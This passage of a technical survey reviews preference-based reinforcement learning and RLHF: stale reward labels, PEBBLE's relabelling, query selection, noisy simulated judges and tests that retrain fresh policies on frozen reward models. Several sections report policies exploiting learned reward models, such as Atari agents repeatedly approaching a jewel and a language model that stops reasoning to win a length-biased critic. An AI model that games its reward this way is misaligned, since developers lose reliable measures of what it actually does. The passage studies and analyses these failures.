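Two studies of language models give direct evidence about preference labels. In *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), the reward model became slightly worse when it trained only on comparisons between the updated policy and the previous one, though the policy's performance was affected less. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) reports on chat models in production, where developers kept adding new batches of comparisons to the old ones. Reward models correctly predicted about 55–60% of the preferences in later batches of static chats and 50–55% in interactive chats, compared with 50% for guessing. A model whose training data included the newest batch reached 74% on that batch's static chats and 67% on its interactive chats. Accuracy on older batches stayed the same or rose slightly as developers added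 new data.

Old labels were therefore a poor guide to new responses, but keeping them did no visible harm. *HPSv3++* (2026) extends a reward model for generated images to newer image generators. To keep the model from forgetting, the method restricts the direction of each training update so as to preserve earlier accuracy.

Other experiments vary which behaviour the judge sees while keeping all the labels. Hu and colleagues modified PEBBLE, a method for simulated robots, to pick clips from the newest 10 trajectories on most tasks instead of the newest 100. This change alone clearly improved performance on three walking and running tasks. On a fourth task, picking from 50 trajectories removed the benefit. Picking from 5 didn't always help, possibly because the clips were too similar.

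Hu and colleagues support their approach with a bound. If the average reward error on the current policy's behaviour is at most ε, the average error in the estimated long-run value of that behaviour is at most

ε / (1 − γ) + α

γ is the discount factor, which sets how much future rewards count, and α is the error from estimating values under the learned reward. With the γ of 0.99 used in the experiments, a reward error of 0.01 can produce a value error of up to 1. The bound shows why the learned reward must be accurate near the current policy, but it covers only what the policy already does. Improving the policy also requires estimating the value of actions it rarely takes.

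Asghari and colleagues compared four labelling schedules on a language model with 9 billion parameters, using a larger model as the judge. The first version collected all its labels from the starting policy. The second retrained from scratch after every 25,600 labels, on everything collected so far. The other two updated the reward model and the policy after every 64 labels, and one of these chose its pairs by disagreement. The three versions that collected labels from later policies all did much better than the first. The version that chose pairs by disagreement needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the first version's result with 200,000.

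As described, the two fastest versions update the reward model once per batch of 64 labels and keep no old labels. So a reward model can keep improving without stored labels, provided that it doesn't make hundreds of passes over the newest ones. However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the labels' age, because these versions also trained the policy on four times as many pairs of responses per batch of labels as the first version did, and they used a modified update rule that prevented a late collapse in performance.

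Experiments from Pong to language models give strong evidence that labels should keep arriving as the policy changes, but the case for deleting old labels is much weaker. Recent systems often keep them all, like the robot-arm system in *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026), which fits its reward model to a growing set of comparisons. None of these experiments varies the limit on stored preference labels while holding the labelling schedule and the policy training fixed. A synthetic judge would make it inexpensive to run that test with the same 5,500 Atari labels and a buffer of 1,000, 3,000 or 5,500.

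## Simulated robots with a replay buffer of relabelled experience

The Atari agents learned only from their latest behaviour, so they discarded each piece of experience after brief use. An off-policy algorithm reuses the experience in its replay buffer many times, so it needs much less new experience, but the stored reward scores become outdated whenever the reward model changes. *PEBBLE* (Lee, Smith and Abbeel, 2021) dealt with this on simulated robots by rescoring the whole buffer after every change.

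### How an old score distorts learning

PEBBLE uses soft actor-critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm with two kinds of network. The critic estimates the long-run value of each action, and the policy learns to choose actions that the critic values highly. The critic learns from stored transitions. Each transition contains a state, an action, the reward and the next state, and gives the critic a target:

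target = reward + γ × (estimated value of the next state)

The discount factor γ is 0.99. SAC also adds a bonus for varied behaviour, which the examples below leave out. Training reduces the squared difference between the critic's estimate and the target.

Suppose the reward model scored a transition at 0.8 when the agent stored it, but scores it at 0.2 after new labels arrive. If the next state has an estimated value of 10, the old score gives a target of 10.7 and the new one gives 10.1. If the buffer keeps the old score, a critic that already estimates 10.7 has no error, so the new labels don't affect it. After relabelling, its squared error is 0.36, and training lowers the estimate. If half of the similar transitions in the buffer have old scores and half have new ones, the critic settles at about 10.4, which is wrong under both reward models.

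These errors add up over time. Suppose the robot is standing still, so the same transition repeats forever. The long-run value is the reward divided by 1 − γ, which is 80 under the old model and 20 under the new one. Relabelling lowers the next target only from 80 to 0.2 + 0.99 × 80, or 79.4, because the estimated value of the next state still reflects the old rewards. Each full update removes 1% of the remaining error, so halving it takes 69 updates.

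In PEBBLE the critic's error can take much longer to shrink, because the next state's value comes from a delayed copy of the critic that moves 0.5% of the way towards the critic every two updates. Halving the error takes about 28,000 updates if the robot stands still forever, while on the walking and running tasks new labels arrive every 20,000 timesteps. Standing still is close to the worst case, and an error that is the same for every action does no harm, because the policy only compares actions. But the critic can still reflect old reward models for some time after the buffer has been relabelled.

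### PEBBLE step by step

1. **Exploration before labelling.** For the first 10,000 timesteps there are no labels. The agent gets a reward for reaching states far from those it has already stored, measured by the logarithm of the distance to a near neighbour.
2. **Queries.** On the walking and running tasks, the judge compares a batch of pairs of 50-step clips every 20,000 timesteps, or about 20 episodes. PEBBLE usually picks pairs for which the predicted preference is closest to 50%.
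3. **Reward update.** An ensemble of three reward networks trains on all the comparisons so far, using the cross-entropy loss.
4. **Relabelling.** The new reward model rescores every transition in the buffer.
5. **Policy update.** SAC trains on random samples from the buffer while the agent adds new transitions. The process then returns to the second step.

Exploration gives the judge more varied and coherent behaviour to compare than a random policy would. It also fills the buffer with transitions whose rewards measure only novelty. Relabelling replaces those rewards with task rewards, so the agent can learn the task from experience it gathered before the judge had labelled any comparisons.

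Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE on three walking and running tasks with 400, 700 and 1,400 comparisons, using a simulated judge that always chose the clip with the higher true reward. With 1,400 comparisons, PEBBLE performed as well as SAC trained on the true reward. Their updated version of the method of Christiano and colleagues, which used PPO, fell short of PPO trained on the true reward even with up to 2,100 comparisons. Six robot-arm tasks needed more comparisons, from 2,500 to 50,000, and PEBBLE again matched SAC. The results are reported as learning curves averaged over ten runs.

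The researchers also judged comparisons themselves. They taught a one-legged robot to do a backflip with 50 comparisons, where Christiano and colleagues had used 900. They used 200 comparisons each to teach a four-legged robot to wave a leg and a two-legged robot to walk on both legs. An agent trained on the benchmark's own reward had achieved the maximum score by walking on one leg, so the "true" reward in these experiments does not always match what people want.

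Lee and colleagues compared versions of PEBBLE with and without relabelling on the four-legged walking task, using 1,400 comparisons and ten runs. Relabelling significantly improved performance, and adding exploration then improved both the speed of learning and the final result. Relabelling matters a great deal here because the labels arrive over about 400,000 timesteps. Without it, 20,000 timesteps after the last labels, only about 5% of the buffer would have scores from the final reward model. The ablation covers a single task, and old scores should do less harm on tasks where the reward model settles early.

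### What relabelling leaves unrepaired

Relabelled scores match the latest reward model, but they can still be wrong. In the earlier example, the transition's true reward might be 0.8, and the new reward model might give 0.2 because no one has labelled anything like it. Relabelling would then replace a correct score with a wrong one, for this transition and every similar one in the buffer.

The newer reward model should be more accurate on average, because PEBBLE keeps all its comparisons, whereas the Atari system caps its label buffer. But the comparisons cover only part of the experience the model has to score. Each one covers two clips of 50 timesteps, so 1,400 comparisons cover at most 140,000 of the first 400,000 timesteps on the four-legged task, and 100 comparisons cover at most 10,000. The model extrapolates the remaining scores, and rescoring the buffer more often doesn't improve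 them.

### Which past policies remain in the buffer

PEBBLE's published algorithm only adds to the buffer, but a buffer with limited space usually discards its oldest transitions first, so its size determines which past policies the agent still learns from. After a million timesteps, a buffer with room for a million transitions holds data from every policy since the start, and the newest 20,000 timesteps make up 2% of it. A buffer with room for 100,000 holds data from only the last tenth of training, and the newest 20,000 timesteps make up 20% of it.

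With a large buffer, the critic trains mostly on situations that the current policy may no longer encounter. The reward model also has to score more kinds of behaviour accurately with the same number of labels. With a small buffer, the critic can forget the results of behaviour that the policy has abandoned. For example, once every transition in which the robot fell has left the buffer, the estimated value of the actions that led to falls may drift upwards, and the policy may try them again.

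Hu and colleagues tested a compromise, hybrid replay, which takes half of each training sample from the newest trajectories (the newest 10 on most tasks) and half from the whole buffer. In a buffer of 500 trajectories, this raises the newest 10's share of the sample from 2% to 51%. Performance was worse when all samples came from the whole buffer, but about the same when 80% came from the newest trajectories. They didn't test 100%, which would amount to a buffer of only 10 trajectories. Their results are evidence for giving recent experience more weight, but not for deleting older experience.

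### Labels on behaviour that the policy has abandoned

The buffer also limits which clips the judge can see. The standard implementation of PEBBLE picks clips from the newest 100 trajectories. If it picks them at random, each clip has a 10% chance of coming from the newest 10, so only about one comparison in 100 is between two examples of the policy's most recent behaviour.

Hu and colleagues call this problem query–policy misalignment, because the labels go to behaviour that the policy no longer produces. Their remedy, as in the experiments described earlier, is to choose clips only from the most recent trajectories. On the three tasks where this change improved performance by itself, they found that the clips PEBBLE chose by disagreement had low probability under the current policy, and that the clips chosen with the remedy were substantially more probable.

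This need not contradict the convergence proof for DPS, in which the agent must keep comparing whatever it is unsure about, because that proof allows unlimited comparisons. An agent with only 100 comparisons has to accept a reward model that is poor in most places. When Hu and colleagues drew 20% or 50% of the clips from the entire buffer, hoping to find better behaviour, performance fell.

Local labels may provide little information about a much better behaviour elsewhere. Hu and colleagues rely on SAC to find such behaviour. Its bonus for varied behaviour makes the policy try new things, and removing the bonus hurt performance. The labels are then needed only to evaluate what the policy finds. This approach is reasonable when random variation can gradually lead the policy to the better behaviour, but it offers no guarantee when that behaviour is far away.

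The full method, Query-Policy Alignment (QPA), combines recent clips, hybrid replay and data augmentation. The augmentation cuts 20 pairs of shorter snippets from each labelled pair. In the ablations, QPA needed both recent clips and hybrid replay, and data augmentation helped in most cases.

### SURF and results with few labels

*SURF* (Park, Seo and colleagues, 2022) also trains the reward model on unlabelled clips from the buffer, to get more from the same labels. When the model assigns at least 99% probability (99.9% on some tasks) to one of two clips being better, SURF uses that prediction as a label, called a pseudo-label. SURF also crops the clips at random, on the assumption that a judge's preference between two clips would stay the same if they were slightly shorter or shifted.

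A pseudo-label contains no new information about the judge. It would also have little effect on the original pair, because a label's effect on the predicted reward gap is proportional to 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that answer. That is at most 0.01 here, compared with 0.5 for a pair to which the model gives even odds. But SURF crops the clips after assigning the pseudo-label, and the model may be less confident about the cropped versions. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from learning to score slightly different clips of the same behaviour consistently. If the model is confidently wrong about a new behaviour, pseudo-labels reinforce the mistake.

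Park and colleagues report a success rate of nearly 100% on a robot-arm task with a few hundred comparisons, against about 50% for PEBBLE. Hu and colleagues ran both methods alongside their own, with five runs per setting, and found a more mixed picture:

| Task | Comparisons | PEBBLE | SURF | QPA | SAC with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged robot, walking | 60 | 205 | 544 | 672 | 949 |
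| Two-legged robot, walking | 150 | 571 | 830 | 862 | 949 |
| Cheetah, running | 100 | 521 | 462 | 653 | 812 |
| Four-legged robot, walking | 1,000 | 491 | 458 | 670 | 925 |
| Humanoid, standing | 5,000 | 28 | 45 | 79 | 503 |
| Humanoid, standing | 10,000 | 385 | 333 | 467 | 503 |
| Robot arm, opening a door | 3,000 | 80% | 50% | 84% | 100% |

QPA had the highest average of the three preference-based methods in all 15 settings that Hu and colleagues tested. SURF beat PEBBLE in nine, but not on any of the three robot-arm tasks. With 60 comparisons on the two-legged robot, QPA's lead over PEBBLE is far larger than the variation between runs. On the four-legged robot, both methods have standard deviations of about 300 points, so QPA's 179-point lead over five runs is inconclusive.

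The humanoid results are hard to explain by sampling error. Doubling the number of labels reduces standard errors by only about 30%, yet PEBBLE's score rose from 28 to 385. How long the labels last may matter more. With 50 comparisons every 5,000 timesteps, 5,000 labels run out after 500,000 timesteps and 10,000 after a million. After that, the policy can keep changing while the reward model stays fixed. On some four-legged tasks, QPA initially improved faster than SAC with the true reward, but stalled once the labels stopped.

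Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati (2023), in *Exploiting Unlabeled Data for Feedback Efficient Human Preference based Reinforcement Learning*, also begin by observing that most stored trajectories never affect the reward model. They assume that the judge would like any unlabelled trajectory, and train the reward model to score it more like the preferred clips than the rejected ones. They report almost 100% success on a robot-arm sweeping task, compared with about 75% in SURF's published results. The assumption is odd, since a buffer contains plenty of bad behaviour from early in training. They also tested only two tasks.

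### Judges who make mistakes

Nearly all these results come from a simulated judge that never makes a mistake. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, built a benchmark with six simulated judges:

| Judge | How it answers |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Always prefers the clip with the higher total reward |
| Stochastic | Follows the Bradley–Terry curve |
| Mistake | Like the oracle, but gives the wrong answer 10% of the time |
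| Skip | Declines to compare if neither clip reaches a minimum reward |
| Equal | Calls a tie if the rewards are close |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of each clip |

The myopic judge reduces the weight of each step by 10% for every step that follows it. In a 50-step clip, the last 10 steps have about 65% of the total weight.

PEBBLE and the PPO-based method both learned fairly efficiently from the oracle, skip and equal judges, but often performed poorly with the stochastic and mistake judges. Those two judges give wrong labels for different reasons, and extra labels would help with one more than the other.

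The stochastic judge is the only one of the six that answers exactly as the Bradley–Terry model assumes, so the poor results with it probably come mainly from having too few labels.

The mistake judge violates the assumptions of the Bradley–Terry model. It picks the better clip 90% of the time, however large the difference, which under the model implies a reward gap of 2.2. If A is better than B and B is better than C, the gap between A and C should be 4.4, and the judge should pick A over C 98.8% of the time. It does so only 90% of the time, so no reward function can reproduce its answers, even with unlimited labels. Christiano and colleagues allowed for random answers in their preference model, which addresses this kind of error if the assumed rate is right. Lee and colleagues instead tried label smoothing, which moves every label slightly towards a tie, and found it ineffective.

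On the four-legged task, the skip and equal judges gave better results than the oracle. This may be because the oracle has to pick a winner even when two clips are almost equally good, so its answer doesn't show how close they were, as a tie would. When Lee and colleagues compared ways of choosing pairs on this task, selecting uncertain pairs worked best, even though the equal judge called more of them ties. Choosing pairs to cover the buffer more evenly did no better than choosing at random. They also found no large gain from asking more questions early or late in training, so the falling rate of questions in the Atari experiments may not have been essential.

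### A bound with separate terms for states, labels and optimisation

Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025), in *Predictive Preference Learning from Human Interventions*, collect preferences from a person's interventions rather than from comparisons of clips. The person watches a simulated car and its predicted path over the next 10 steps (one second), and takes over if the path looks dangerous. The method, PPL, treats each takeover as a preference for the person's action over the agent's, in the current state and in the next L predicted states. The policy learns directly from these preferences and from imitating the person. PPL has no reward model, so it has no stored rewards to relabel.

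With human drivers, PPL reached a success rate of 76% after 10,000 steps, of which people controlled 2,900. The best of the other methods reached 46%. The whole experiment took about 12 minutes.

Cai and colleagues bound how much worse the agent can be than the person. Their bound on the difference in expected reward is

U / (1 − γ) × [ √( (ε + 4 × (βM + ln 2) × δ_label) / (2β) + βM² / 8 ) + 2 × δ_state ]

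The three kinds of error have separate terms:

- δ_state is the distance between the states the agent visits and the states in the preference data.
- δ_label is the distance between the recorded pairs of actions and the pairs that the person and agent would have produced in those states.
- ε is the optimisation error, the amount by which the agent's preference loss exceeds the person's.

The distances range from 0 to 1. U is the largest difference in long-run value between two actions in the same state, and β is a parameter of the preference loss. M is an upper bound on the log ratio between the probabilities of any two actions, for both the person and the agent.

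Increasing L adds states that the agent is likely to reach, which should reduce δ_state. But the person might act differently in those later states, so δ_label grows. In the driving experiments, success rose as L went from 2 to 4 and eventually fell at larger values, which is consistent with the bound.

The bound is much less useful numerically. The largest possible difference is U / (1 − γ), so the bound is informative only if the bracket is below 1. Even if all three errors are zero, the term βM²/8 remains. With M = 5 and the β of 0.1 used in the experiments, the bracket is then 0.56. M = 5 already requires that no action be more than about 150 times as probable as another. At M = 9 the bracket exceeds 1. A smaller β reduces βM²/8 but increases the effect of the label and optimisation errors.

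The bound also requires the preference data to represent a distribution of states, not just a finite list. The proof defines δ_state by how often each exact state appears in the dataset. The driving task has continuous, 259-dimensional states, so the agent almost never visits exactly the same state twice, and δ_state is close to 1 however good the data are. To avoid this, δ_state has to refer to the distribution the data came from. The proof would then also need to bound the error from using a finite sample, but the theorem has no term for the number of interventions.

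The theorem covers only the preference loss. With a trained network in place of the human driver, the full method succeeded 81% of the time, imitation alone 42%, and the preference loss alone 4%. Cai and colleagues suggest that imitation keeps the policy from moving too far from the demonstrations.

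## Training a new policy on a finished reward model

The robot experiments measured policies that trained alongside their reward models, so they don't show whether another policy could learn well from a finished reward model. An experimenter can test this by freezing the reward model, training a new policy on it from scratch without further labels, and measuring the new policy's true reward. In *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) call the original policy the sampler, because it produces the behaviour that the judge compares, and the new policy the relearner. A relearning failure occurs when the sampler did well but the relearner earns little true reward.

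### How a policy can succeed with a poor reward model

In the earlier parabola example, a straight-line reward model refitted to the newest comparisons becomes flat as the policy reaches the best action, 1, so the policy stops there. But the finished flat line can't guide a new policy that starts near 0, because it gives every action the same reward. If sampling error has left the slope at 0.1, the new policy will move past 1 and keep going, and its true reward will fall without limit.

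Each version of the line only had to be right near the sampler's current actions. McKinney and colleagues argue that such a method learns a policy and can't accurately be said to learn a reward function. The distinction matters to a developer who wants to reuse the reward model with a better algorithm or a different network, but not to one who only wants the policy and can throw the reward model away.

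A relearner can also do badly because its training algorithm fails, even when the learned reward is good. Comparing the relearner's learned reward with the sampler's helps to distinguish this failure from a flaw in the reward model. If the relearner earns more learned reward than the sampler but less true reward, it has exploited a mistake in the reward model. If it earns less of both, it probably failed to optimise, perhaps because the learned reward gave it too little guidance early in training.

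### The first test, on Atari games

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran an early version of this test on nine games: Beamrider, Breakout, Enduro, Hero, Montezuma's Revenge, Pong, Private Eye, Q\*bert and Seaquest. Their system collected 6,800 synthetic comparisons over 50 million training steps and kept all of them. For each game, they froze the reward model from the best run and trained a new agent on it from scratch.

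New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained alongside their reward models, although a finished model should make learning easier because it has all its labels from the start and never changes. The new agents did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, even though using the best run should have favoured them. In those games, the predicted reward rose dramatically during training while the game score fell, so the agents had learned to exploit flaws in the reward model.

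Some of the loopholes probably come from the timing of rewards. A comparison constrains only the total reward over a clip of 25 steps, so a reward model can fit the labels well even if it gives reward a few steps too early. If it rewards an agent for approaching a jewel instead of picking it up, the agent can approach the same jewel over and over. Ibarz and colleagues found that the learned rewards matched the true ones less closely over short intervals than over long ones, and they attribute the exploits to this mismatch. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, rewards are so rare that many pairs of clips contain none, so the judge can only rate them as equal.

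Ibarz and colleagues saw some temporary drops in score during ordinary training, but the policy persistently exploited the reward model only when that model was frozen. They conclude that online feedback was effective in preventing this exploitation. The result also means that the reward model still needed corrections after 6,800 labels.

### Eight times the training with the same number of comparisons

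The Atari reward model was small and received only four frames, so misspecification may have contributed to its failures. McKinney and colleagues largely ruled out misspecification in their tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot whose true reward depends on its forward speed, with a penalty for large movements. They used a version that gives the reward model everything that determines the true reward, and the network was easily large enough to represent such a simple function. Their synthetic judge also followed the Bradley–Terry model exactly. The likely causes of any failure were therefore too few comparisons and poor coverage.

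The sampler trained with SAC and relabelled its replay buffer after each reward update, as in PEBBLE, but without the initial exploration stage. The judge compared 2,000 randomly chosen pairs of 50-step clips, in 50 rounds of 40. McKinney and colleagues varied only the sampler's total training budget. A budget of 1 million steps allowed 20,000 steps per round, and 8 million allowed 160,000. For each budget, they ran reward learning ten times and trained five relearners on each finished reward model.

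The larger budget improved the samplers and made the relearners worse. The results appear as learning curves with 90% confidence bands. The 50 relearners at each budget shared ten reward models, so there is less evidence about reward models than if each relearner had used its own.

McKinney and colleagues think the extra training concentrated the comparisons on good behaviour. In the two datasets they plot, the comparisons from the 8-million-step run are mostly between high-reward clips, while those from the 1-million-step run cover the range much more evenly. Suppose a sampler takes 480,000 steps to learn to run well. Those steps span 24 rounds and 960 comparisons in the shorter run but only three rounds and 120 comparisons in the longer run, so the longer run's standard errors for the stages between flailing and running are nearly three times as large. The sampler has already passed through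 those stages and no longer needs accurate rewards there, but a relearner has to start with them.

This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it, because changing the budget changed both the comparisons and the amount of optimisation between rounds. The published curves also show only the true reward, so we can't tell from them whether the relearners exploited the reward model or never learned to run. A better test would keep the 8-million-step budget and take half the comparisons from the early part of the replay buffer.

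*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) provides some indirect support. It reports that, on HalfCheetah, a policy trained on a reward model frozen right after random exploration did as well as one trained on the true reward. Data from poor behaviour can therefore be enough for this task, although that reward model was not trained on comparisons.

If the hypothesis is right, the labels that most help a policy trained alongside the reward model may be bad for a new policy trained on the finished model. Hu and colleagues improved their policies by labelling only recent behaviour, which concentrates the comparisons even more. Their results are for policies trained alongside the reward model, and may be little evidence of how useful that model is for training a new policy.

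### Two grid worlds

McKinney and colleagues also ran experiments in small grids, where they could compute the relearner's policy directly from the learned reward. A training algorithm therefore can't have caused any bad results in these experiments.

One grid has 20 × 20 squares and two rooms joined by a narrow gap, and the agent earns reward for staying in the inside room. The samplers mostly stayed there, so the comparisons contained little information about the outside room. With a single reward network, some relearners did much better than their samplers, but almost as many did much worse and earned close to nothing. With an ensemble of five networks, every relearner did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers themselves did about equally well in both cases, so the usual evaluation would not have shown the difference.

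The single networks gave some outside squares very high rewards by accident. Such an error does harm only if it exceeds the best reward inside the room, which averaging makes less likely. Suppose the best inside reward is 10, and each network's errors on 200 outside squares are independent and average zero, with a standard deviation of 4. The largest error is typically about 11, enough to draw the relearner out of the room. Averaging five networks reduces the standard deviation to 1.8 and the largest error to about 5. Averaging would not help if all five networks made the same mistake, just as averaging five straight lines fitted to the same part of a parabola would not recover the curve. The HalfCheetah runs used a single network, so they don't show whether an ensemble would have prevented those failures.

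The other grid has 10 × 10 squares and a reward in one corner. Training the sampler for longer improved both policies at first, then made little difference. The relearners did slightly better than their samplers, and a larger budget did not significantly harm them. McKinney and colleagues suggest that a sampler in such a small environment either finds the best policy for its current reward model or fails to explore at all, so the gradual decline seen in HalfCheetah does not occur.

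They also used EPIC distance to measure how far the learned reward was from the true one. EPIC distance ignores differences in scale and certain other differences that can't affect the best policy. It began to increase after 400,000 steps, but the relearners did no worse. A relearner's good performance therefore doesn't prove that the reward model is accurate either.

### Two different quantities to bound

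Let J(π) be the true expected reward of a policy π, and let π\* be the best policy. A regret bound for a learning agent limits the sum of

J(π\*) − J(πₜ)

over the policies πₜ that it runs while learning. The frozen-reward test comes closer to measuring

J(π\*) − J(π̂)

where π̂ is the best policy according to the finished reward model. *Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) defines this gap for language models, with the KL penalty included in J.

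The gap can be large even when the sampler's regret is low. Suppose action A has a true reward of 1, B and C have 0, and the reward model gives C a reward of 5 because nobody has compared it. If the sampler settles on A and never tries C, its regret stops growing. But a new policy trained on the reward model would choose C, so the gap is 1, the largest possible.

DPS avoids this problem because it computes its policies from scratch in every round, using freshly sampled rewards, so it would soon try an overrated action and learn from the judge's answer. Once its policies have converged, its rewards are good enough to train a new policy in the same environment, though they can still be wrong in directions the proof doesn't cover. PEPS has a policy guarantee without using a reward model at all. Unlike DPS, deep-learning systems adjust one policy continuously, and that policy may never try the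 actions that the reward model overrates.

A small gap doesn't imply an accurate reward either. Without a KL penalty, doubling every reward leaves the best policy unchanged. With a KL penalty, the gap is zero only if the rewards are correct up to a constant for each prompt, but it can be close to zero even when some errors are large. Suppose all responses are equally good, β is 0.1, and the reward model underrates by five points a response whose probability is 0.00001. The gap is then about a millionth of a point. An overestimate of the same size would make the gap far larger, as in the earlier example of a rare response.

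### Later tests on control tasks

Later relearning results are milder than those on HalfCheetah. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards* (2024) reports tests with PEBBLE's reward models. On the two-legged walking task, new policies typically did slightly worse than the originals. On the four-legged task, they did worse, equally well or better, depending on the number of labels.

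*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill, 2025) provides a regret bound and a relearning test. Its method learns a correction to a human-written reward function. Each comparison pairs a trajectory from the current policy with one from a fixed reference policy.

The regret bound applies to a version of the algorithm with extra exploration, which the main experiments left out. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this version in three random environments with six states each. Regret grew more slowly than √T, as predicted, but they had divided the theorem's margin of uncertainty by 1,000. If the margin is too large, the algorithm can't rule out any policy in a feasible number of rounds.

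For the relearning test, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues trained new policies on the repaired rewards for traffic control, pandemic policy and blood-glucose control. All three did nearly as well as possible. Training for more steps than the repair used improved the pandemic policy further but made the glucose policy worse. A reward that passes the test at one training length may therefore fail it at another, so they recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps as the repair. Their rewards may have worked better for new policies than the HalfCheetah ones did because the reference policy kept the comparisons from concentrating on the latest behaviour, and because the original reward function still applied where there were no labels.

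### Finished reward models for language models

Ordinary RLHF trains a language model on a frozen reward model. The conditions are easier than in HalfCheetah because the compared responses come from the model the policy starts from. Even so, McKinney and colleagues cite a 2022 result by Bai and colleagues in which a chat assistant's reward model predicted people's preferences less accurately as the scores of the responses rose.

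A language-model equivalent of the HalfCheetah test would train a reward model and a language model together, freeze the reward model, and then retrain the original language model against it. No published experiment seems to do exactly this with preference comparisons. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) come close in *Unlocking the Critic*. They trained a language model on mathematics problems with automatically checked answers, along with a critic that predicted whether each answer would be correct. They then froze the critic and used it as the only reward for training a slightly earlier version of the same language model.

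On responses from late in the original run, the critic scored a random correct answer above a random incorrect one 96% of the time. But among equally correct answers to the same problem, it scored shorter ones higher. When Li and colleagues used its raw score as the reward, the language model stopped reasoning. With a correction for length, the model at first did better than one trained on checked answers, then lost that advantage. Turning the corrected score into a pass or fail solved the problem, because a higher score no longer increased the reward for an answer that already passed, and the model matched ordinary training. This is good evidence that a finished scorer can be reused if the reward is capped, but the experiment did not use a fresh policy or preference labels.

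A finished reward model may also suit one language model better than another. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that results after PPO dropped significantly when the reward model and the policy had different base models or different training prompts. When the base models differed, even reward models with top benchmark scores often failed to help. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) finds that the reward model that produces the highest true reward depends on the language model being trained.

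Relearning tests are becoming more relevant to language models because more systems update the reward during policy training. *Cooper* (2025) trains the policy and reward model together and reports less exploitation than with a static reward model, and *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026) describes a shift towards such methods. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) introduces Dynalize, in which a separate language model looks for undesirable behaviours that the reward model seems to reward and writes penalties for them. Dynalize discards a penalty once the policy no longer triggers it. This suits the policy in training, but the final set may lack penalties for exploits that this policy gave up early, and a new policy could rediscover them.

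## Four rounds of data collection for a language model

Christiano and colleagues collected labels continuously while the policy trained. Language-model developers who want fresh labels usually repeat the whole training sequence in rounds instead. They can't use a theorem about one fixed dataset to decide whether to keep the old labels in each new round or continue training from the old policy.

### Weekly and monthly renewal

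*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early system of this kind, a chat assistant with 52 billion parameters built at Anthropic. Crowdworkers chatted with the models and picked the more helpful of two responses at each turn. They made 44,000 comparisons with a model before any reinforcement learning, then 52,000 with best-of-n sampling, usually with n = 16. Over about five weeks, the researchers then deployed newly trained models roughly once a week and collected another 22,000 comparisons, or about 4,400 a week. Each time, they added the new labels to the old ones and retrained the reward model and the policy from scratch.

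They wanted new labels because their reward models were less accurate on pairs in which both responses scored highly. They suggest three reasons: good responses are harder to tell apart, the data contained few of them, and two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, which makes the choice between them close. Labels on a better policy's responses can fix only the shortage of good responses in the data.

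They also split their labels in half, fitted a reward model to each half, and trained a policy on one of the models. Both models gave the policy similar scores until about 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used for training gave it higher scores than the other did. Because both halves came from the same source, this gap probably understates the total error.

To test whether newer labels helped, Bai and colleagues compared two runs with equal numbers of labels. One used the 44,000 comparisons from the first model, and the other used about 15,000 from each of the three sources. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture, so the gain can't come from having more labels. But there was only one pair of runs, their training prompts also differed, and the crowdworkers had probably improved during the project.

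Even with the new labels, the reward model's accuracy varied with the source of the responses. The final model, trained on all the data, correctly predicted 74% of held-out choices between the first model's responses, 70% between responses from best-of-n sampling and 67% between responses from the newest policies.

Meta's *CharacterFlywheel* report describes a more recent schedule, in which reward models received new batches of labels on 23 September, 18 October, 18 November and 29 December 2024, at intervals of 25, 31 and 41 days. As the Atari section noted, these models predicted preferences in later batches poorly. On static chats, the September model's accuracy fell from 72.5% on its own newest batch to 57.2% on the October batch, then stayed at about that level. Nearly all the loss appeared within the first 25 days, which suggests that monthly updates were too infrequent to keep the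 reward model accurate on new responses. However, the batches may also have differed in their prompts and annotators, so the changing policy may not explain the whole drop.

Regular renewal didn't prevent overoptimisation either. Meta checked each new version with two reward models, one trained on public users' chats and one on internal chats. Version 12's win rate against its predecessor was 70.7% under the first model but only 43.7% under the second. In a week-long test with real users, usage per active user fell by 2.9%. The developers then decided to keep the win rate under the first model below 65%, and ideally near 60%. This limits how far one round can exploit a reward model, although they chose the threshold after seeing which versions had succeeded and failed.

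In a conversation, the policy also changes the prompts, because its earlier replies are part of what it responds to next. Bai and colleagues found that their reward model overestimated how much crowdworkers would prefer later policies. Much of this overestimate disappeared when the reward model scored those policies' own conversations instead of their replies to conversations written by other models. When Meta's developers compared prompt sources directly, training on prompts from the latest model's chats raised use per active user by 10.6% compared with training on prompts from earlier models' chats. Collecting new labels on responses to old prompts would not capture this change in prompts.

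### The four-round experiment

Neither project tested different ways of combining the rounds. *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes a two-round test with agents that build towers on request. It also added the new labels to the old ones and left open how best to alternate training and data collection. Wolf and colleagues studied this question using a gold reward model instead of people.

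The policy was a Pythia language model with 410 million parameters, trained to follow written instructions. The proxy reward models had 70 million parameters in most runs and 160 million in others, and the gold model had 7 billion. In each of four rounds, the latest policy wrote two responses to each of 1,000 instructions, the gold model labelled the pairs, and a new proxy trained on the labels. The policy then trained with PPO for 6,000 steps. Nearly every setting had eight random seeds.

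The KL penalty was very weak, with β = 0.0001. It subtracts only 0.02 points at 200 nats from the starting policy, so it did little to stop the policy from exploiting errors in the proxy. The experiment is therefore a good test of the reward models, but its conditions are probably harsher than most developers would face.

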